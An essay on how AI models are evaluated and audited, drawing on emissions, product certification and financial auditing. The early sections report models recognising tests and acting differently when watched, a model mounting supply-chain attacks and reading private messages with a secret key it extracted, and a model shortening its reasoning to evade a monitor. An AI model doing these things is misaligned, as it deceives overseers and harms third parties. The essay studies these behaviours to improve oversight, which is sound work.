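Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 five months later and could not produce meaningful results because evaluation awareness was too high. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason. Declining was better than reporting a clean result, which readers could have mistaken for evidence that the model was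 safe.

Apollo had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. It had three days to test the model and could read its reasoning on only two of them. At a high reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Astra also behaved much better than its predecessor. Without the warning about harm, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo believed these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given its evaluation awareness and the short testing period.

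METR had anticipated this in June. It was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra does misbehave much less, but that could also be because OpenAI's alignment training worked.

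One way to tell these apart is to check whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. That experiment shows that a model can treat tests differently when it has been trained to do so.

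Counting how often a model mentions being tested may also miss awareness the model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier for each model would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models hold some internal distinction between tests and ordinary use, whether or not they mention it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

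When a model has a high rate of evaluation awareness, the evaluator needs some other reason to think a good result would hold in actual use, though the result may still be accurate. Awareness can make a model behave better because it treats the task as graded, or worse because it treats the situation as unreal.

### UK AISI's supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra

In UK AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, awareness of being tested might have made the model look worse. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It wanted to see whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack by targeting software that other people use, even though that software was not part of the exercise. Other AI models simulated every response from the outside world, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI's filters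 against hacking were off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* noted, so the upper bound on its rate is looser. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before the institute's account, gives a lower figure for Astra of 60 in 499 runs, or 12%. Rates like these depend heavily on the set-up. They are good evidence that the behaviour is not rare under such conditions, but they don't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

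When UK AISI more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500 (0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%). Clear instructions therefore help, but users won't always write them, and a model that sometimes ignores an explicit limit needs other safeguards too. Astra often asked for permission before acting, which neither of the older models did. But it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even in some cases where it had recognised in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

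The institute saw simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that the target is fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. However, a model that attacks real systems because it mistakes them for a simulation is still dangerous. In earlier real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

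OpenAI's own tests gave nearly the opposite ranking of the two models. After the Hugging Face breach, the company planted tempting but forbidden targets in a set of very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training generally. It cautioned that a rate of zero on two planted targets did not show that the model would respect every limit. Astra would seem much safer than Sol from OpenAI's test alone, but more dangerous from UK AISI's. Both results can be correct as claims about outputs, but neither supports a general claim about propensity.

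### Volkswagen's defeat device

Car regulators faced products that could recognize a test long before AI evaluators did. Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, in which the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the pollution controls worked fully. On the road, the software cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

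Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passing results. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to fit portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that the two Volkswagens had emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers could find the discrepancy without knowing about the software. California's regulator followed up with its own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing the software.

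AI evaluators should likewise compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use, but this is harder for a model than for a car. The Volkswagens exceeded the limit on most ordinary drives, so a few trips were enough to expose them. A model might misbehave once in 10,000 tasks, and someone would have to read each record and judge whether the action was wrong. Nitrogen oxide emissions are also a single quantity with a legal limit, whereas a model can misbehave in ways nobody has thought to measure.

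Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model may learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, so an honest developer might not know about the problem, and investigators may find no engineer at fault and no line of code that causes it.

The signs that reveal a test are also less predictable. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models mostly relied on a prompt's format, while the larger models it tested reasoned more about the situation and recognised benchmarks they had memorised. Removing the obvious signs may therefore stop working with the next model. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the institute by name, despite attempts to prevent this, and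 worked out who was operating it.

Monitoring a model might change what it does, whereas measuring the Volkswagens on the road did not change how they ran. In one of OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it evade the monitor.

### Realistic tests, records of real use and training

Evaluators can try to make the model less aware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* reports that editing prompts and adjusting activations changed small models' behaviour in about 71% of cases, using 200 prompts that the models tended to recognise as tests. Anthropic also suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated during some of its alignment tests. Adjusting a model's internals requires white-box access, and an evaluator can't be sure that the adjustment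 removed only the awareness.

Evaluators can also build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a replacement. Another AI model simulated tool responses, and a monitor rated what the two models did. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's rate of 0.063% would mean about 630 flags per million tasks. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

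This seems to be the most realistic test described so far, and it covers far more situations than a few invented scenarios would. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine record from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Still, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI found a similar drop in serious flags, about 57%, after excluding tasks in which either model had shown awareness. This is evidence against stated awareness explaining the improvement, but it doesn't rule out awareness that the models didn't express in their reasoning.

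A bigger weakness is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags might come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. The test also covers only the final turn of each conversation, and OpenAI's staff may use agents differently from the public.

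Records of real use avoid the problem of realism, and they can cover enough tasks to detect rare failures. An agent that handles a million tasks a day would complete three million in three days. But zero flags in three million tasks would put the failure rate at no more than one in a million only if the monitor caught every failure. If it caught half of them, the limit would be two in a million, and if the agent had learned to evade the monitor, there would be no useful limit. Records of real use also capture failures only after any harm has happened. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

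Training records may help explain why a model behaves well. An evaluator could compare checkpoints to see whether misbehaviour fell before the model became more aware of being tested, which would suggest a real improvement, or fell mainly in runs where the model mentioned a test. Apollo's four-month engagement at OpenAI, which includes access to checkpoints and relevant training data, might allow this comparison. In the hidden-objectives experiment, the teams that found the planted fault also had the training data. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

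Purpose-built tests also tend to target faults that someone has already seen. UK AISI based its supply-chain test on earlier incidents, and OpenAI wrote its test with forbidden targets after the Hugging Face breach. UK AISI considers such incidents valuable for designing tests, but it calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". Reading records of real use and training is probably the best available way to find these new failures, because a reader can notice something strange without having designed a test for it.

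## Standards, assurance levels and product certificates

Even with clearer instructions, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its exercise in 2 of 500 runs of UK AISI's supply-chain test. The acceptability of that rate is hard to judge because nobody had decided beforehand what rate would count as a failure. A standard, which is a published set of requirements, can set a test's pass threshold before anyone knows the result.

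The timing matters because people can read the same results in many reasonable ways. Suppose there are ten plausible criteria for an acceptable model, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of meeting each one. The unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing if the developer has to name one criterion before the test, but about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the developer can choose afterwards, because it then needs to meet only one of the ten. Real criteria overlap, which would lower the second figure, but choosing afterwards would still help the unsafe model. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff who believe their model is safe will tend to find the reassuring criterion more convincing.

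Evaluation, audit and certification differ mainly in whether there is such a line and who drew it.

| | Line between pass and fail | Who draws it | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Optional | The evaluator or the developer, if anyone | Measurements and observations |
| Audit | Yes | In accounting, an outside rule-maker; in AI, often the developer | An opinion on whether the company met the criteria |
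| Certification | Yes | A standards body, regulator or owner of the scheme | A certificate, often with a mark on the product |

Much of what people in AI call auditing is evaluation. When an evaluation has a threshold, the developer has usually set it. For instance, OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" hacking ability that it applied to Astra, and it can change that definition.

An evaluation can be substantive without a pass mark. Security testers who try to break into a company's network don't need one, because the company can fix the weaknesses they find. A pass mark becomes important when someone wants to rely on a pass or to say that a developer has failed.

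### How a product certificate works

Certifying an electric kettle usually goes something like this:

1. A committee of manufacturers, test engineers, regulators and others writes the standard. It covers hazards such as electric shock and overheating, with a test and a limit for each.
2. The manufacturer sends samples to a laboratory, which tests them and records exactly which design and components it tested.
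3. Inspectors visit the factory to see whether it can keep making the kettle that the laboratory tested.
4. The certification body allows the manufacturer to put a mark on that model.
5. Inspectors return, ideally without warning, and compare kettles from the production line or from shops with the original file. The manufacturer has to report any change that affects safety, and the certifier may require a new test.
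6. If the kettles no longer match the file or meet the standard, the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate, and the manufacturer has to stop using the mark.

Some product certification schemes don't include factory visits. In many schemes, an accreditation body also checks that the certifier is competent. AI evaluation has no equally settled system for checking evaluators. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence it should expect of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

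A shopper can learn about a hazard from the mark only if the standard covers that hazard, the sample met the standard, and the kettle in the shop matches the sample. Certification has failed badly in cases where one of these conditions didn't hold.

### Energy Star, PIP and Grenfell

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than similar ones. In 2009 and 2010, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how hard the label was to get. Its investigators invented four manufacturers and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that officials approved 15, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

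A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. A petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator was also approved. An automated system handled that application, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description, because the efficiency figures looked plausible. A dehumidifier supposedly 20% more efficient than any on the list did prompt a question, but the fake company got its approval after replying by email that the figure was correct, without offering evidence.

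Energy Star set clear limits, but nobody checked most products against them. Manufacturers reported their own figures, and the programme relied on their honesty, on competitors' complaints and on some testing of products already on sale. Buyers still relied on the label. Real companies tried to order from two fake firms they found on the Energy Star list, and federal agencies had to buy certain labelled products.

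The German certifier TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, and approved its implant design, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. For years PIP instead filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced each visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. The inspectors focused on documents about the design and the quality system. They didn't test implants or check the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

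French health inspectors discovered the switch in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had received them. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, as the company has maintained, but a check that works only when manufacturers are honest is of limited use. Under current EU rules, certifiers of such devices must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

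The third case involves the cladding and insulation on Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017. In its final report in 2024, the public inquiry accused the manufacturers of "systematic dishonesty". The products had been through real fire tests, but the tests and certificates gave a false picture of what builders were buying:

- Arconic sold cladding panels that builders could either rivet flat or fold into box-like cassettes. The cassettes did far worse in fire tests. Arconic did not share that result with the British Board of Agrément, which issued a certificate in 2008 that didn't warn of the difference. Grenfell had cassettes.
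- Celotex's insulation failed a large fire test in early 2014. For the next test, the company added fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors. The wall passed, and Celotex left the boards out of its marketing.
- Kingspan relied for years on a 2005 test of a wall containing its insulation, although it had since changed how it made the insulation.

AI evaluation could go wrong in the same ways. An evaluator may test one configuration of a model while customers use another. A developer may add safeguards for the test that it never gives customers, or keep citing results for a version it has since retrained. This could easily happen without dishonesty, because AI developers change their models so often.

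### Evidence that certification can work

GAO's investigation also contains some evidence in favour of certification. Officials approved 14 of the 16 fake products that didn't need third-party verification and never answered about the other two. Of the four that did need it, they rejected a ventilating fan and a light bulb because neither had the required confirmation from an outside body. They approved an air cleaner after accepting an emailed assurance that it met a laboratory's safety standard, and never answered about a string of lights. Two rejections are a tiny sample, but the contrast suggests that an outside check stops fraud if officials contact the outside body and does little if they take the applicant's word.

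Energy Star overhauled its certification after the report, as Wendt describes in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. From January 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required an approved laboratory to test each product and an approved certifier to review the results. Certifiers also had to retest a share of products each year. According to the EPA's own summaries, more than 90% of retested models have generally met the standard.

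That figure doesn't show that labelled products improved. In 2009, before the change, the agency's inspector general tested 60 labelled products, and all but one met the standard, so most real manufacturers seem to have been reporting honest figures already. The reform's clearest achievement is that it made it much harder to get a label for an invented product, such as a petrol-powered alarm clock, because the applicant would now have to send one to a laboratory.

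Researchers have also studied whether certified companies perform better. This is hard to establish because well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. Levine and Toffel (2010) tried to account for this by matching nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut their air pollution more than the others.

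King and Lenox (2000) found a much worse result for Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme whose members pledged to follow a code of conduct but did not yet need outside certification. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The three studies cover different industries and outcomes, so they don't isolate the effect of outside checks, but together they make it plausible that certification does some good, at least for the outcomes the standard covers.

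### The AI standards that exist

Most AI standards cover how to test a model but don't set the result it must achieve. The US standards agency NIST outlined a standard on AI testing that would help people design suitable tests but would not prescribe particular methods, because AI and the methods for testing it are changing quickly. An international specification for judging the quality of AI systems, listed by the AI Standards Hub, contains no exact metrics or thresholds, on the grounds that these vary from system to system. A company can therefore follow such guidance fully and still release a dangerous model.

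Government institutes are at a similar stage. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives third-party evaluators shared guidance from nine countries and the European Union, but only on automated tests. According to UK AISI, participants in the network's discussions had not agreed on how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be. They also noted that evaluations don't always measure risk.

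One NIST programme comes closer to a product test. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), it scores models that developers submit on data the models were not trained on, uses the same metrics for every model and publishes the results. Withholding the data makes it harder to train a model for the test. But comparable scores only show which model did better, and someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

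AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, sets minimum requirements for the evaluation, not for the model. The current version dates from December 2025. Its first-named author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of US CAISI, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. As summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. They should be open about their methods.

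AEF-1 is more useful than a list of good intentions because an evaluation can fail its conditions. Adan and colleagues used it to assess African evaluation projects, though they caution that it suits some of them imperfectly because it was written with outside tests of companies' systems in mind. One project was an international test of models in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran the models, built the scoring tools and led the analysis, while Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them. Adan and colleagues judged that Kenya's part did not meet the conditions for freedom of analysis or independent access, even though the report credited the Kenyan institute's staff.

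Evaluators can adopt AEF-1 but can't satisfy it alone, because the developer grants most of what the standard requires. SecureBio follows practices that build on AEF-1 in all its model assessments, yet its time with OpenAI's Astra was far too short by that standard. A standard like this could still give evaluators a reason to refuse bad terms, or at least a simple way to tell readers which conditions a developer did not meet.

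### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also can't tell from a standard for evaluators how much confidence to place in a particular result. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The proposal accompanied the launch of Brundage's auditing institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he described in *The Launch of AVERI*.

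| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, plus wider company practices | The whole company | The whole company, including its computing hardware |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff from several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; safety-related messages; the right to examine anything | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent teams |
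| Should catch | Dangers that ordinary tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |
| May miss | Practices that differ from the documents; any concealment | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Entirely new ways of cheating |

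When Brundage and colleagues proposed the levels, they judged that current practice reached AAL-1 at best. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027. Their rough cost estimates range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

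The engagements that followed don't fit neatly into one level. Apollo Research's engagement at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, and its access goes well beyond AAL-1, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview. METR's access at Anthropic resembles AAL-3 in some respects, but its October review of Anthropic's risk report relied on the report alone, so the review was probably AAL-1 at best. The level has to describe the work behind a particular conclusion, because the same evaluator can work at very different depths for the same company.

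An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A developer that advertised "an AAL-3 audit" without giving the conclusion would leave customers unable to tell whether the audit was favorable.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The levels follow financial auditing, where the wording of the conclusion depends on the depth of the work. After a limited review, which consists mainly of asking questions and looking for odd patterns in the figures, the accountant reports having found nothing to suggest that the accounts are wrong. After a full audit, which supports reasonable assurance, the auditor states an opinion that the accounts are fair. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions follow this pattern. At AAL-1, the auditor reports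 finding no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor confirms that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Financial auditors have to plan for the possibility that managers are lying, although they often fail to catch the lie, so AAL-2 is not equivalent to a full financial audit. Auditors aim to catch most concealment only at AAL-3. PIP might well have passed an examination that made the same assumption as AAL-2.

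In a financial audit, "reasonable assurance" means reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and accounting rules define most of what counts as one. AI auditors have adopted the same levels of assurance, but what they are giving assurance about is less clearly defined.

### What AI lacks

Suppose a company records $10 million of profit in December on goods that customers didn't receive until January. Under accounting rules, that profit normally belongs to January. If the company made about $100 million that year, its auditor might treat errors above roughly $5 million as material, so this one would need correcting. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company is well run, and another auditor would probably reach the same conclusion.

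*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* pointed out that AI evaluators have no such rules. When METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, it had no outside rule for how to count the runs in which the model cheated. Such a rule would be fairly easy to write. It would stop anyone from picking the most convenient figure and make different evaluators' figures comparable, though it wouldn't make those figures accurate.

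The comparison with accounting works better for specific factual claims, such as a developer's claim that it tested a model before its staff used it. An auditor has much less to check in a claim that "the risk is low", because nobody has agreed what "low" means or which evidence would be enough.

The comparison with product certification has a different problem. A certified kettle stays the same, but Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A developer could freeze one set of weights and have a certifier test it, and an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to check that the model in use is the one they examined. But behaviour also depends on the system prompt, filters and connected tools, all of which can change without retraining.

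Certifiers could require a new test after every important change, as they do for kettles. If a developer made one such change a month and each test cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, testing one system would cost about $3.6–7.2 million a year. A large developer could easily afford that. Staff time is probably the bigger obstacle, since evaluators have few people and an AAL-1 audit usually takes at least a few weeks.

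### Whether examining the company helps

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company to deal with constant change. They argue that an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company that built it. The company may have a riskier model used only internally, or may have changed the settings since the test. Components that are safe on their own may become dangerous when combined. The product customers see may also be well protected while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without its safeguards.

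A company's procedures also tend to change more slowly than its models. If a developer reliably tests each new version, blocks release when a test goes badly and investigates incidents, an auditor who confirms this also learns something about the developer's future models. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. At AAL-3, a certificate would automatically become invalid after an important change. This approach resembles factory surveillance, and it does a lot to solve the problem that AI systems keep changing.

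Auditors who check a developer's procedures need a standard to compare them with, and in AI that standard is often the developer's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of seven large developers and found that they fully covered only one of four kinds of risk, information security. The policies only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. A developer can faithfully follow a weak policy, and one that expects an audit has a reason to promise less in its policy.

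Companies can already be certified against an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to have a system for identifying and dealing with AI risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, and later disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Someone worried about such hacking can learn little from the certificate, because the standard sets no limit on how often a company's agents may do it. For the same reason, the hacking doesn't show that the certifier did a bad job.

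Examining the company is also harder to reduce to a fixed list of checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that it may be hard to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need. If auditors check only a list of documents that the company knows in advance, they are in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland's inspectors at PIP.

So outsiders still need to set some of the limits for AI. The usual objection, that any limit would soon be out of date, has some merit. Models solved UK AISI's Zero Energy hacking test much sooner than the institute had predicted. A committee that takes years to agree on a limit for hacking ability would probably set the wrong one.

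But some useful rules don't depend on how capable models are. A standards body could specify how evaluators count runs in which a model cheats, how many days they get, which changes to a system require a new test, and whether a developer may use a model internally before testing it. It could also require each developer to state what result would make it delay a release. The developer would still set that threshold itself, but it would have to do so before the test.

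## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even if a standards body fixes the pass mark in advance, someone still has to run the tests and interpret the results, and a developer would usually rather hire someone who will pass its model. People mostly discuss this as a problem of money, but an evaluator can depend on a developer in at least five ways:

- Who appoints the evaluator?
- Who pays, and does the amount depend on the findings?
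- Who can end the engagement, or decline to renew it?
- What other business do the evaluator and the developer do together?
- Where did the evaluator's staff work before, and where might they want to work next?

An evaluator that a developer doesn't pay may still depend on the developer for access or have other financial ties to it. The British government pays for UK AISI, but a developer can stop sending it models. An evaluator may have no contract with a company while one of its researchers, a former employee of the company, still owns shares in it.

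Dependence most obviously affects what evaluators report, but it can also affect what they find. An evaluator who doesn't want to discover a fault can run fewer tests, or accept the first innocent explanation of a strange result, without writing anything false.

### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best evidence on these questions comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private firm each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

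Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the usual system and changed the rules for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
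3. Engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent engineers took measurements for the researchers and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

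Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports were not mainly due to incompetence.

Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Better auditing might not have reduced pollution much if the regulator had ignored the reports.

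The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the same plants got all of them. Perhaps the repeat measurements caused nearly all of the improvement, and auditors chosen by the plants would have been just as honest if they had expected someone to check. Random assignment and central payment remove an auditor's reason to please the plant, but they don't provide a reason to work hard, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee could invent the readings without visiting the plant. The new fee differed in size as well as source, so some auditors may have done better work simply because they could afford to.

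Credit ratings provide some evidence of how payment alone affects ratings. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This fits the suspicion that raters favour whoever pays them, but it doesn't show that the higher ratings were less accurate, since a company may share more information with an agency it has hired.

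### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the Texas energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting and tax work.

In February 2001, senior partners at Andersen, Enron's auditor, discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They worried about its accounting but expected its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. The next month, after Enron's managers complained about Carl Bass, an internal accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, Andersen removed him from any role in the audit. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

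Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2002, a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Enron as a warning about financial dependence and emphasises the consulting fees Enron paid its auditor, Andersen. But nearly half the money was for the audit itself, so even without any consulting work, Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose by displeasing Enron.

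Research on consulting fees is mixed too. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned larger consulting fees from a struggling client were no less likely to warn that it might fail.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed four of the five parts of independence, at least partly:

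- Appointment: a committee of independent board members, not the managers, must hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work.
- Ending the contract: the same committee decides whether to keep the auditor.
- Other business: the auditor may not sell the client certain services, such as bookkeeping, designing its financial systems or running its internal audit. Most tax work is still allowed if the committee approves.
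- Staff: the partner in charge must rotate off the audit after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year.

The company still pays its auditor. Congress also chose not to require companies to change audit firms periodically, so a firm can keep a client for decades. It is hard to say how much these rules helped, because the same law also introduced outside inspections of audit firms.

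AI developers could copy the appointment rule fairly easily. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee, drawn from the board of the foundation that oversees the company. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can take disputes to this committee in its current pilot with OpenAI. The committee could also choose the evaluators. Its members would still have some loyalty to OpenAI, but they wouldn't be responsible for releasing the next model on time.

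### Whether reputation keeps evaluators honest

An evaluator's concern for its reputation might make most of these rules unnecessary. An auditor's signature is valuable only because people believe it. DeAngelo (1981) argued that a large audit firm has more to lose than a small one from cheating for one client, because it could lose many other clients if it were exposed.

Clients seem to care about their auditor's reputation. In 2002 the German company ComROAD turned out to have invented most of its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) found that the share prices of other companies audited by KPMG, ComROAD's auditor, fell about 3% around the revelations, and that more KPMG clients than usual left the firm that year. In Japan, Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left the audit firm after regulators suspended it over a fraud at a cosmetics company.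 Shareholders in both countries rarely sued auditors, so fear of lawsuits doesn't explain much of this.

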